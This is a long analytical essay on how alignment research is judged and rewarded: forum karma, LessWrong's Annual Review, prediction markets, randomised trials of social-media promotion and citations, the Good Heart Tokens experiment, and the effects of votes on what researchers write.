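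A count of citations in forum posts alone would also miss influence elsewhere, such as the 2025 journal paper that credits Jermyn's post on latent adversarial training. The same commenter complained that forum authors often cite no earlier work, or cite only other forum posts. If so, a researcher whose ideas spread mostly among academics would look less influential than one whose readers write on LessWrong.

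Still, among measures that are easy to collect, link counts are probably the best complement to karma. Adding a link takes more effort than voting, and a grantmaker can open a few of the linking posts to see what people did with the idea.

### Forecasting the Review

The results of LessWrong's Annual Review come a year late, so they are of little help to a grantmaker deciding this month. LessWrong has tried to get earlier estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price indicates the chance the traders give it. When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on the site Manifold on whether the post will make the Review's top 50. Traders use a play currency called mana. A "No" share bought when the price is 14% costs 86 mana and pays 100 if the post doesn't make the top 50.

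Every market opens at 14%. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* (2025) explains this figure. It lists 4,244 posts from 2024, fewer than the team's later count, and 364 of them had at least 100 karma. If all 50 winners come from those 364 posts, each post's average chance of winning is 50 / 364, or about 14%. The average is lower if any winners have less than 100 karma, as some may well have.

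The author made mana by betting against posts that obviously wouldn't win, such as a fundraiser, the community survey results and the news of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death. Many of these markets had no other traders. The author reported earning about 10 mana for each 100 risked, so one mistake would wipe out the profit from ten wins. According to a comment on the post, the LessWrong team was in effect paying for better predictions, and the author reported that a team member had welcomed the extra traders.

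Nobody appears to have scored these forecasts against the results, but there are reasons to expect little from them. A market that stays at 14% because no one has traded on it can be right on average but doesn't help tell one post from another. In Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, one trader had moved the price to 24%. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists several of LessWrong's markets with five to nine traders and prices from 2% to 9%. Manifold's prices in general also tend to start too high. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that they overstated the chance of "yes" by about 8 percentage points early on and 1 point near the end.

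Traders may profit from spotting posts with almost no chance of winning, but this hardly improves the forecasts. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a winner as 1 and a loser as 0. Lower scores are better. Leaving all 364 markets at 14% gives a score of about 0.118. If traders correctly mark 100 posts down to 1%, the remaining 264 should stand at about 19%, and the score improves only to about 0.111. Most of the uncertainty is about which of the plausible posts will win, and reducing it takes traders with opinions about the content.

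The markets also share one of karma's weaknesses, because a post gets a market only if it reaches 100 points. Jermyn's 52-point post wouldn't have qualified. Young's more ambitious proposal in *Karma Police* was to rank the EA Forum's posts by forecasts of their results in a future review, and Young rated it nine out of ten for closeness to an ideal ranking. That might work if many informed people traded on every post, but the LessWrong markets suggest that most posts would attract no traders.

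### Can Review voters judge technical work?

Voters in the Review have more time, but they may still lack the expertise to judge technical posts. In a discussion of one year's Review, a user said much of the AI material was so technical that they often couldn't cast an informed vote. The same user worried that AI posts would swamp the rest, and noted that a voter could spend all 500 points by giving +1 to 250 posts on a subject they liked and −1 to 250 on one they didn't. The team expected to present the winning AI posts separately from the others, which would weaken the incentive to vote this way. But voters who can't follow a proof or an experiment would still help decide which technical posts win.

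Rohin Shah had similar doubts about using the Annual Review for alignment research. In the 2023 thread where Habryka encouraged researchers to do this, Shah predicted that reviewers wouldn't catch many problems. He thought most people who comment on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper. He expected them to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, when a reader needs to know how far to trust the result.

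Another commenter objected that a reviewer doesn't need to be better than the author, only prone to different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but kept his prediction. A member of the LessWrong team argued that individual reviews would be useful even if few people wrote them, and that it would help to know which of the top posts other researchers disputed. The team member also suggested that checking details might be more useful soon after publication, and that a review two years later would suit big-picture questions better. If that is right, a good result in the Annual Review is some evidence that an idea lasted, but weak evidence that the experiment behind it was sound.

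It can be hard to tell from the totals whether experts think little of a post. After the 2019 results came out, a colleague of the mathematician Scott Garrabrant was surprised that "Thoughts on Human Models", which Garrabrant had co-written, had ranked so low. The post argues that it could be safer to build advanced AI without detailed models of people. The colleague thought it was one of the five or so most important alignment posts of the previous five years, but hadn't reviewed it, partly for lack of time and partly because it seemed improper to praise it without giving detailed reasons. Garrabrant suspected that the post ranked lower because it offered no alternative plan.

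Another researcher then went through the post's arguments and found most of them unconvincing. Voters may have ranked the post low because they missed its point, or because they understood it and disagreed. The long technical discussion that might have helped them decide took place after voting closed.

Some of the most informed criticism never reaches forum voters. Shah said he gave authors detailed feedback, usually on papers and usually in private. Making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers who lacked the background and hold himself to a higher standard.

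## Does attention on social media change a paper's reception?

Alignment papers also reach people who never open LessWrong. Authors often announce a new paper on X (formerly Twitter) in a thread of short posts that gives the main claims, shows a figure or two and links to the full text. Accounts that specialise in new machine-learning papers may then share it with a much larger audience. Newsletters, such as LessWrong's email of curated posts, send subscribers a few selected items, and AI companies publish blog posts alongside their papers.

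In many sciences, papers that get more tweets also get more citations. The tweets may bring in readers who later cite the paper, but a good or fashionable paper would attract both tweets and citations even if neither caused the other. Whether tweets lead to citations matters to anyone who judges researchers by their citations. MATS, for example, counts citations when it follows up its former fellows. If attention produces citations, fellows with popular threads will look like better researchers than they are.

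### Two accounts that share papers

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied machine learning influencers, looking for accounts that regularly posted about new papers, had a large audience and didn't mainly promote their own work. Only two qualified, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 different papers and Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. AK also shared about two-thirds of Komatsuzaki's papers. Half the papers were shared within 24 hours of appearing on the preprint site arXiv, and 95% within a week.

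The researchers then tried to match each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and the same conference or journal. Both papers had to be free to read and fall into the same broad bands for number of authors, the authors' citations and their h-index (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Among the papers that qualified, the researchers chose the one with the most similar title and abstract, as measured with a language model. This gave 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki, about three-quarters of each account's papers.

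The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for matched papers. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12. The abstract gives the medians for shared papers as two to three times those of the matched papers, which is right for Komatsuzaki (2.6 times) but too high for AK (1.7 times), who shared seven times as many papers.

To check that the shared papers weren't simply better, the researchers compared conference reviewers' scores for the two papers in a pair. They could do this for 939 of 7,222 pairs and found no significant difference.

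They also tried to estimate how much of the gap sharing had caused. They counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top half of the sample, and found that shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be highly cited. When they counted only the top quarter, the gap was 16 points, and for the top tenth it was 9. They then corrected for differences in quality by subtracting the gap in review scores:

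effect = (C₁ − R₁) − (C₀ − R₀)

Suppose 60% of influencer-shared papers and 41% of unshared ones are highly cited, while 52% of shared papers and 48% of unshared ones have high review scores. Subtracting the 4-point gap in review scores from the 19-point gap in citations leaves 15 points. In the real data, this correction made the estimated citation gaps smaller, but all of them stayed clearly above zero.

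Weissburg and colleagues think these accounts help readers, much as journalists do, by picking papers out of the thousands that conferences accept each year. They worry that two people's choices could narrow what the field reads. From 2018 to 2021 both accounts mostly shared papers from American institutions, while the American share of AI papers in public repositories fell and China's grew. Some of this difference may come from researchers abroad who list an American employer. The researchers recommend that influencers feature a wider range of topics, authors and institutions. They also want conference organisers to address their slow review cycle, which leaves many papers out of date by the time of the conference, and they propose a workshop and a panel of influencers, companies and academics to discuss solutions.

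### What the matching misses

AK chose one paper in each pair and either passed over the other or never saw it. If AK is good at spotting work that others will want to build on, the chosen papers would have done better anyway.

It does seem possible to spot such papers early. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), models given only the titles and abstracts of two papers predicted which would get more citations with about two-thirds accuracy. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Among submissions with similar review scores, those that authors had ranked higher later got significantly more citations. So papers with the same review score can have quite different prospects, and an experienced curator may notice the difference.

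Hype also weakens the correction, which assumes that anything the matching missed affects review scores and citations equally. Weissburg and colleagues list "hype" among the things they couldn't measure, and it probably raises a paper's citations much more than its review scores.

One of the published sample pairs shows how rough the matching can be. Komatsuzaki shared "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models", which measures how much language models repeat their training data word for word. Its match was "How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?", which studies the benefits of training on altered copies of the data. Memorisation raises privacy and copyright questions for companies that sell language models, so the memorisation paper would probably have drawn more citations even if Komatsuzaki had never shared it.

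Weissburg and colleagues also matched papers by year, not by month, and didn't require control papers to have appeared as early preprints, so some of the shared papers may have had several more months to collect citations. They acknowledge that they can't be sure of the cause without a randomised trial, in which chance decides which papers get shared.

### Trials that chose papers at random

Medical and life-science researchers have run several such trials. The most striking result came from *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* (Luc, Archer et al., 2021), which randomly divided 112 articles on heart and chest surgery into two equal groups. A network of surgeons tweeted one group, four articles a day for two weeks, and retweeted them to a combined audience of about 53,000 followers. After a year, the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average and the others 0.7. On X, 10,035 users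 shared the paper.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, doubted that tweeting about the articles had increased their citations. In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), he complained that the authors hadn't given the source of their citation counts or answered requests for their data. Two of them sat on the journal's editorial board. Davis then rebuilt the dataset from a list of the articles in an earlier publication. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tweeting Study Yields No Benefit* (2020), the tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations about 2.4 years after publication and the others averaged 4.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. Davis also found 16 editorials and 3 reviews in the sample, which was supposed to contain only original research.

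The authors replied that the dataset was their intellectual property and that later citation counts couldn't be used to check a one-year result. Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, answered that citations don't disappear, which is a strong objection. The tweeted articles could have gained 2.4 more citations after one year and led by only 0.6 later if the untweeted articles had started ahead or caught up afterwards, but Davis found no advantage for the tweeted articles in any year. The result deserves little weight unless the authors release their data.

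Trevor Branch, a fisheries scientist who joined the discussion under Davis's post, was already running a larger trial with ten other scientists active on Twitter, described in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024). Each scientist had between about 4,000 and 48,000 followers and took one journal in their field. In each of ten rounds, a random number generator picked five new articles from the journal. The scientist tweeted the first in their usual style, with a short summary, a picture and a link, and the other four were controls. This gave 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls.

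In the five journals with daily download figures, the tweeted articles had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the day after. Three years later, the tweeted articles had about twice as many tweets as the controls. But they averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar against 12.0 for the controls, and 8.6 against 8.0 on Web of Science, and neither difference was statistically significant. One reason may be that the average tweet led only 18 people to click through to the article.

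The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The p-value implies that the Google Scholar result is consistent with anything from about a tenth fewer citations to a third more. Branch and colleagues estimated that a 12% gain would have reached significance with 330 tweeted articles, and a 7% gain with 770. Even trials of those sizes would miss such gains about half the time, so detecting them reliably would take more than twice as many articles. The trial would almost certainly have detected a doubling of citations.

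*Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial with a longer follow-up. It covered 177 neurosurgery articles, half of which had received a single post from the journal's account. After 4.5 years, the promoted articles averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5, again not a significant difference. The posts hadn't increased visits to the articles' web pages either, so they had little chance of affecting citations. The account had fewer than 5,000 followers even in 2025.

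The table adds three earlier trials that Branch and colleagues describe.

| Field | Articles promoted / not promoted | Promotion | Follow-up | Citations, promoted v. not promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 65 / 65 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 2 years | 4.11 v. 3.65 |
| Cardiology | 347 / 347 | Tweet, plus 24 hours of free access | 2.5 years | 12% more |
| Headache medicine | 24 / 24 | Press releases, graphics and posts on many sites | 2 years | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
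| Thoracic surgery | 56 / 56 | Tweet and retweets by a network of surgeons | 1 year | +3.1 v. +0.7 (Davis, at 2.4 years: 5.5 v. 4.9) |
| Life sciences | 110 / 440 | One tweet by a well-followed scientist | 3 years | 13.4 v. 12.0 |
| Neurosurgery | 89 / 88 | One post by the journal | 4.5 years | 12.8 v. 16.5 |

The six trials' results are more alike than their conclusions. If Davis's figures replace those of Luc and colleagues, five trials found between 7% and 19% more citations for the promoted articles, and the sixth found 23% fewer. Some teams reported an effect and others reported none, partly because gains of this size are close to the threshold of statistical significance in small samples. The conclusions also depend on the statistical method. The cardiology result was highly significant as published, but according to Branch and colleagues it is no longer significant once the analysis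 accounts for how widely citation counts vary.

The promotions also differed. Free access in the cardiology trial may have attracted readers by itself, and the headache campaign involved much more than a tweet. A gain of about 10% seems a fair guess for ordinary promotion, though there may be no gain at all. The papers AK shared were 71% ahead of their matches, and those Komatsuzaki shared were 158% ahead, so most of that gap probably comes from which papers the accounts chose, unless sharing works much better in machine learning.

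Social media attention might change a paper's reception. Branch and colleagues note that scientists' accounts with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public as from science, and the general public doesn't write papers that could cite the work. An account that only shares machine-learning preprints presumably has more followers who will cite one. Machine-learning researchers also publish very quickly and often have several similar papers to choose from, so they may well cite one they happened to see.

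AK could settle much of this by randomizing which papers to share. AK shared about 160 papers a month over the period that Weissburg and colleagues studied. If AK drew up a shortlist twice that long and shared a random half of it, in a little over two months AK would promote as many papers as the largest of the six trials. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on machine-learning papers.

### Likes, upvotes and stars

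Attention could still be a useful early sign of a good paper even if it doesn't cause citations. *TweetPap* (Jain and Singh, 2021) collected 367,124 tweets about arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019. Papers with one tweet averaged 7.9 citations, and papers with five averaged 21.2. *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used the same tweets to compare each paper's likes with its citations a year later. Nine of the ten busiest accounts were bots, which had posted more than half of all the tweets. With the 30 busiest bots removed, the rank correlation between likes and citations, which compares only the order of the papers on each measure, was −0.10. Among papers with at least one like, it was 0.035.

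These two results can both be true. A few famous papers that everyone tweets about and cites can raise the average steeply while the ordering of all the others is close to random. For a grantmaker comparing two ordinary papers, the ordering matters more than the average. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) also found only a weak correlation between online attention scores and citations across 13,000 AI papers.

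Guandalino and colleagues had more success with GitHub, where programmers share code and "star" projects they like. The correlation between a paper's citations and the stars of projects that mentioned it was 0.26 in 2019, and 0.37 for about 95,000 AI papers published in the year to June 2025. Some of the later papers were nearly a year old when the researchers counted the stars, so the higher figure isn't purely a forecast. Starring a project takes hardly more effort than liking a post, but people who star a project are more likely to want to use the work. Stars would be of little use for conceptual alignment research, which often comes with no code.

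News coverage may be a better sign than tweets that a paper will be highly cited. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), papers that the mainstream media covered within a year of publication were nearly three times as likely to end up in the most-cited 5% as papers that people mentioned on Twitter. Journalists cover far fewer papers than Twitter users do, so this may mostly reflect how selective journalists are.

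AI researchers also upvote new papers on Daily Papers, a page run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wolf and Ríos (2026), in *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?*, counted 6,524 papers there in 2025 and named AK as the main curator, so AK's choices now reach readers through a second channel. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, analysed 13,388 papers from the list, which covers about 2% to 3% of what appears on arXiv. The median paper had 13 upvotes, one in ten had more than 52, and the most popular had 664. Papers that combined unusual topics got about twice as many upvotes as conventional ones.

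Du and colleagues argue that this concentration of votes on a few papers clearly separates high-impact work from the rest, but they didn't compare upvotes with citations or any other later judgement. A lopsided distribution isn't enough to show quality, because visible counts can also make success more unequal, as they did in the Music Lab experiment, where every group of listeners heard the same songs.

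### Announcing an alignment result

There seems to be no equivalent study of alignment papers, so researchers who announce them have to rely on experience. One interpretability researcher, who has supervised more than 20 papers, advises authors to build a paper around one to three specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. Many people read only the title and abstract. The researcher half-jokingly recommends spending as much time on each of the abstract, the introduction and the figures as on everything else, and suggests that a good opening diagram would also catch people's eye as the first image in a social media thread.

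The same researcher warns against overclaiming for clicks and thinks better of work that states its limitations early. The two pieces of advice conflict somewhat, because an author who has cut months of work down to three claims has usually cut most of the caveats too, and a thread is shorter still. A careful paper can therefore have a misleading announcement even if nobody lied. An abstract can mislead in the same way, as with the claim of "2-3 times" the citations in Weissburg and colleagues' paper.

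The damage depends on how many people read the paper itself. In the trial by Branch and colleagues, the average tweet was shown 2,973 times and led to 18 clicks. If an alignment thread does no better, more than 99 of every 100 views lead to no click, and people who see only the thread can't tell whether it left out an important condition. People who follow alignment closely probably click more often, but journalists and policymakers may not.

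Forum users sometimes catch overstated results, as in the popular LessWrong critique of Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper. But when the overstatement comes from a lesser-known group, a correction may get far fewer readers than the original thread did.

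## Do karma and attention change what researchers write?

An author who picks an opening diagram because it will look good in a social media thread has let the audience change the paper a little. The larger worry is that votes and attention also change which questions researchers work on. Most of the evidence so far is about selection, meaning which existing posts and papers get noticed, and comparing their scores is enough to show that. Showing that scores change what people write requires following the same authors over time and working out what they would have written without the reward.

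Authors who stop posting make it harder to tell whether karma changes what researchers write. Suppose a forum has 100 authors, 50 of whom write technical posts. If 20 of the technical authors get few votes and stop posting, the technical share of authors falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though everyone who stayed writes the same things as before. To a reader, this would look the same as authors switching subjects. Assigning rewards at random would avoid this problem, but nobody seems to have done that on the alignment forums. LessWrong has tried raising the reward for everyone at once.

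### A week of paid karma

On 1 April 2022, Pace and Habryka announced in *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* that LessWrong would replace karma with tokens worth one US dollar each. The name is a pun on Goodhart's law, and their deadpan argument was that karma was so highly correlated with value that the team might as well pay for it, but the offer of money was real. Only votes on new posts and comments counted, and only if they came from existing accounts other than the author's own. Users could claim between $25 and $600, or name a charity to receive the money. A leaderboard at the top of the site showed who had earned the most.

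Vote-trading started on the first day. Moderators announced that they had caught a user called aphyer, a second account called "aphyer_evil_sock_puppet" and the alignment researcher John Wentworth in a "criminal conspiracy", and fined each account 1,000 tokens. aphyer appealed, noting that the fine was about five times what any writer had earned. A moderator then reset the two users' totals to the value of their top-level posts minus 50, which left Wentworth with 114 tokens and aphyer with −22. Everyone involved was joking, and the second account's name gave the scheme away. People who secretly traded votes for the money would have been harder to catch.

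The next day the team extended the scheme until the end of 7 April, banned voting rings and fundraising, and made each point on a post worth three tokens and each point on a comment worth one. The team wrote in the announcement that it expected paying people for months or years to make the site's culture worse by attracting writers and voters with different motives, but hoped that a single week would get people to finish things they had been meaning to write.

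Some LessWrong users changed what they posted in response to the tokens. One published so many old drafts that they hit the limit of five posts a day, and another posted a draft from a year earlier. In LessWrong's listing for 1 April, Wentworth's post about the cost of college has 368 points, while a post with questions about formalising instrumental goals, a topic in alignment theory, has 7. Wentworth may have planned to write about college anyway, so this doesn't show that the tokens led an alignment researcher to change subject.

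Other people wrote less. Several commenters said the money put them off because they didn't want to look as if they were after it, and one felt that a downvote now took money from someone. Another objected to moderators checking votes for fraud, stayed away for the rest of the week and decided to avoid posting controversial opinions on the site in future. The team said it looked at anonymised records and identified users only in suspicious cases.

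The most detailed account of changing what one writes comes from Gordon Seidoh Worley, who was in the top five when he wrote *How I Got So Much GHT*. He had promised to give away at least $1,000 through a donation lottery and wanted to earn some of it back. He wrote each post in an hour or two, about things he already knew well, such as software engineering, his day job. He avoided controversial topics, and also specialist ones such as AI safety, because he thought people probably don't upvote what they don't understand. He also posted every day and linked back to his earlier posts to get them more readers.

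Worley's case is direct evidence that a reward for votes can move a writer away from AI safety, and he thought he saw others using a similar strategy. But he was writing for money, and he looked forward to the site getting back to normal. He planned to keep a lower bar for posting, since readers hadn't seemed to mind the lack of editing.

In *Taking Good Heart Tokens Seriously, So Help Me God*, a user similarly warned that direct payment would encourage endless comments or a larger number of weaker drafts. A commenter on the original announcement thought that a 200-point post takes more than twice as much work as a 100-point post and is worth more than twice as much. If a 20-point post takes two hours, which is roughly Worley's pace, and each doubling of the score triples the time, a 40-point post takes six hours, so writing lower-scoring posts earns more points per hour.

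| Points on the post | Hours of work | Points per hour | Dollars per hour at $3 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 6 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 80 | 18 | 4.4 | 13 |

A writer who wants money should therefore write many short posts. Another commenter suggested raising each post's points to the power of 1.5 before counting them. The three posts in this example would then earn about 45, 42 and 40 units per hour, which nearly removes the advantage of short posts.

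Ordinary karma adds up as the tokens did, so a researcher who wanted the largest total would also do best with many short posts, or with comments, which several users thought were an easier source of points. Reputation probably doesn't add up this way, because people tend to remember an author's best work. Someone who wants to impress a future employer therefore has less reason to write many short posts or comments.

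The LessWrong team doesn't seem to have published a retrospective or the total it paid out. Anyone could still compare that week's posts with other weeks' posts in the Annual Review, but an average week in 2022 had only about 100 posts, about 11 of which were later nominated, so the comparison would detect only a large change in quality. It also couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of having a dedicated week. One participant said the week worked partly because it set a particular time for writing, and the EA Forum has since got similar results from Draft Amnesty Weeks, which encourage people to publish unfinished drafts. In *All Forum events I've been involved in retrospective*, the organiser judged these weeks a cheap and effective way to generate posts and encourage new authors.

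LessWrong karma had been used as payment once before, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered it for proofreading. A user asked what karma would represent if people could earn it for work as well as from votes. Another replied that it would represent both, and asked whether the work was any less valuable. The work may have been just as valuable, but a researcher's karma total is harder to interpret if some of the points came from proofreading.

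### What feedback does on other sites

Researchers have handed out votes and awards at random on other sites. In *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2025) did this on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Over four and a half months, Jiang sampled 12,182 people who had recently posted an answer and gave some of them a single anonymous upvote. Recipients were about 15% more likely to answer again (for example, 46 in 100 people instead of 40). They posted about 6% more answers over the next three weeks, and the difference between the groups lasted at least four months. The quality of later answers stayed about the same. The effect was strongest for people with little or moderate experience.

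Stack Overflow, like LessWrong, gives users extra permissions as their scores rise. Jiang fitted a model to separate the appeal of these permissions from social motives such as recognition. In the model, the share of people willing to contribute fell to 84% of its normal level without the permissions and to 26% without the social motives. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that most authors on a site like this care more about the votes than about what the votes unlock. Jiang also cites a 2020 study by Xu and colleagues, who found that career prospects explained part of the activity of very active users who could get job invitations through the site.

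An upvote on an answer gets people to write more, but the worry about alignment research is that upvotes will change what people write. Burtch and colleagues (2022) provide the closest evidence in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*. Over two months, they anonymously gave Reddit Gold, an award that users could buy for one another, to randomly chosen posts by 905 people. The recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, especially if they were new. Their posts also became more similar to their own earlier, rewarded posts. A 2019 draft of the study was titled *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty*. The published version is more positive because newcomers, whose posts are more novel to begin with, responded most, so the community still got plenty of new material.

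If alignment researchers respond in the same way, praise would lead them to repeat whatever earned it, whether that was a speculative essay or a careful experiment. Praise would then push the field towards accessible writing only to the extent that accessible writing gets more praise, as it often does on LessWrong. The Reddit awards were random, so the study can't show how much ordinary votes, which reward some kinds of post more than others, would change what people write.

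Downvotes are harder to study because few researchers want to assign them at random. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) instead compared similar comments that had received different votes. They used 42 million comments and 140 million votes from CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment. They trained a model to predict from a comment's text alone what share of its votes would be upvotes. They then paired comments with almost identical predictions, one from the quarter with the highest actual share of upvotes and one from the quarter with the lowest. The commenters in each pair also had similar records. CNN alone provided 35,640 pairs.

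The next three comments by the downvoted authors were worse, by the model's estimate, while those of the upvoted authors showed no consistent change. The downvoted authors also posted about 30% more often than before and the upvoted authors about 20% more often. People who got no feedback posted about 15% less often and were the most likely to leave. (The abstract has it that positive feedback doesn't encourage authors to write more, which is hard to square with the 20%.)

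These results are weaker than Jiang's. The model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual share of upvotes, so voters may have noticed real faults in the downvoted comments that the model missed. The commenters may then have kept making the same mistakes. The extra posting may also not carry over to LessWrong, which limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. The finding about silence seems more relevant. An alignment post that fails usually gets a handful of points and no comments, and most authors would move on to something else after a few experiences like that.

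Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, compared matched Reddit users across 11 million posts and got a more encouraging result. Users who received Gold or a very high score then posted 2% more per day, and their later posts scored 57% higher than those of the matched users. Lambert and colleagues treat the higher scores as higher quality. But scores could also rise because writers had learned to please the crowd or because readers had begun to recognise them, so the study can't rule out the drift that critics of karma fear.

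In another randomised experiment, purely symbolic awards kept new Wikipedia editors contributing for at least a year, according to Innovation Growth Lab's summary. Together with the Stack Overflow result, this is good evidence that small signs of appreciation keep newcomers writing. Nobody appears to have tested whether such signs change which topics researchers choose. The random-vote experiment that could measure snowballing on LessWrong could also test this, if someone recorded what the authors wrote over the following year.

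### Recognition for unpaid work

Many people who post on the alignment forums are not paid for it, so votes and replies are most of what they receive. In *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a discussion of possible changes to voting, a member of the LessWrong team argued that people won't post without some reward, and that the whole point of karma on sites like Reddit is to be part of that reward. Another user thought this attitude was profoundly misguided and contrary to the purpose of a forum.

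The argument started with a proposal to count each downvote two or three times against a user's total, because people hesitate to downvote and almost anyone can "grind karma" by being active. One developer worried especially about commenters who gained karma through superficial criticism. A user who had almost not joined because the community seemed cold replied that a newcomer would take a score of 0 as a sign that nobody cared. The experiments above favour this user's side, since newcomers responded most to a little encouragement.

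Wei Dai's *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019) argues more broadly for taking part in forums. Dai, an independent researcher active on mailing lists and forums since before LessWrong existed, reported that their best ideas had come from there. Dai wrote that commenting feels more like play than work, and that someone who reads a post intending to reply soon notices what background they lack and has a reason to learn it before asking a stupid question. Dai had several times expanded an argument from a reply to one person into a post. Other ideas, including updateless decision theory, a proposal about how an agent should choose its actions, had come from combining partial ideas from several discussions.

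Most of these benefits come from the discussion itself, so a forum without scores could provide them too. In one of Dai's examples, though, a reward changed what Dai studied, apparently for the better. Dai hadn't been following work on counterfactual oracles, a proposed design for a safe question-answering AI, until a contest on the subject made them want to take part. They then read the latest posts and found the topic interesting. Dai also suggested that organisations use money or status to support people who do research mainly by commenting.

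One commenter agreed that alignment was short of ideas, but pointed out that in many fields the most useful contribution is to take an existing idea and show that it works. This often takes a lot of solitary work, which can't be done in the time someone spends on a comment. Dai accepted this and said the advice wasn't meant for everyone. A forum that rewards frequent contributions will tend to favour people who work as Dai does over people who spend six months on an experiment without posting.

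### Researchers who stay away

Dai wrote *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* partly because they had noticed that the vast majority of the alignment researchers at a research retreat rarely or never posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Dai guessed that the reasons included harsh criticism, downvotes, too few upvotes and the feeling of being ignored. Several researchers then gave their own reasons.

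The most common complaint was about the time commenting takes. People found it quicker to talk, and felt that a public comment had to be clear and polished. One worried that quick comments would reflect badly on them, because they would contain mistakes that people readily forgive in conversation. This concern is about reputation, but has little to do with the karma on any particular comment.

One researcher said karma interfered with their motivation and their "research taste", their sense of which problems are worth working on. They didn't want to drift towards the average taste of LessWrong's voters, which they didn't think was that great, and they thought newcomers who found their own direction helped the field more than people guided by what was popular. They also disliked the symbols that mark Alignment Forum karma and members, because these made it hard not to care about status. They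 mostly stayed off the site as a result, so it lost an independent-minded contributor.

Rohin Shah instead thought that most of the audience shared assumptions he didn't, including a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and a preference for exact arguments over methods that tolerate some error. He saw this in the votes, replies and posts. Leaving out newsletters and one retrospective, he thought all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum reflected these assumptions. The third chapter of his series on how AI systems might learn human values gave the view he most wanted to get across, and it got fewer upvotes than most of the rest. He had written the earlier chapters to help readers with the usual assumptions see why someone might hold his view.

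So Shah adapted his presentation to the audience and kept his opinion. He said the lack of people with views close to his own discouraged him more than the assumptions themselves did. Such discouragement could make the forum more uniform even if no one changes their mind. If researchers with minority views post less, fewer readers who share those views will visit, and the next such post will get fewer votes, which may discourage these researchers further.

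These accounts are from 2019, when the Alignment Forum was about a year old, and its audience has changed since then. The popularity of experimental papers such as "Emergent Misalignment" in 2025 suggests that work on present-day models now gets a much better reception. Dai proposed that the LessWrong team survey researchers about why they don't take part, but no survey seems to have followed. Voting records can't replace one because they don't capture researchers who look at the scores and decide not to post.

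## Should established users' votes count for more?

It matters whose votes count most if the people who vote on a forum share narrow tastes, as Rohin Shah felt in 2019. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, a strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma counts nine times as much as a newcomer's. Defenders think this keeps standards up, and critics think it lets insiders decide what everyone else reads. Both sides argue mostly from principle and personal experience, although the Annual Review offers some data.

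### From one vote each to strong votes

On the original LessWrong, every vote moved a score by one point. The team that relaunched the site dropped this rule before the open beta. In *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview*, Habryka (2017) announced that a vote would be worth the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so a user with 25 karma would have a vote worth 2 and a user with 3,125 would have one worth 5. Habryka wanted to help readers find the best posts among many weak ones, and argued that people who regularly have real insights are also better at noticing other people's.

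Vaniver, who had the final say over the site at the time, expected less from the change. In a comment on the announcement, Vaniver guessed that a forum gets a huge benefit from having votes at all, a small one from simple weights and a ban on voting by the newest accounts, and very little from anything more elaborate.

In mid-2018 the developers added strong votes. They had noticed that people upvote a comment either because it was a good thing to say in the conversation or because it is important enough for others to find later. A single button didn't distinguish between them, and gave a casual click as much influence as a considered judgement. The developers hoped that having to hold the button down would be just inconvenient enough to make people save strong votes for what mattered. They tried other logarithmic scales, disliked the results and "just picked some numbers that felt right".

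The new scale made normal votes more equal between users but strong votes less equal. Under the old rule, someone with 3,125 karma added 5 points with every vote. Under the new one, they added 2 points with a normal vote and 7 with a strong one.

Another reason for a steep scale, according to one developer, is that authors will write clickbait, or things that nobody could object to, if a score mainly counts how many people liked a post. Heavier votes for established users help with this audience-size problem only if those users like different posts from everyone else.

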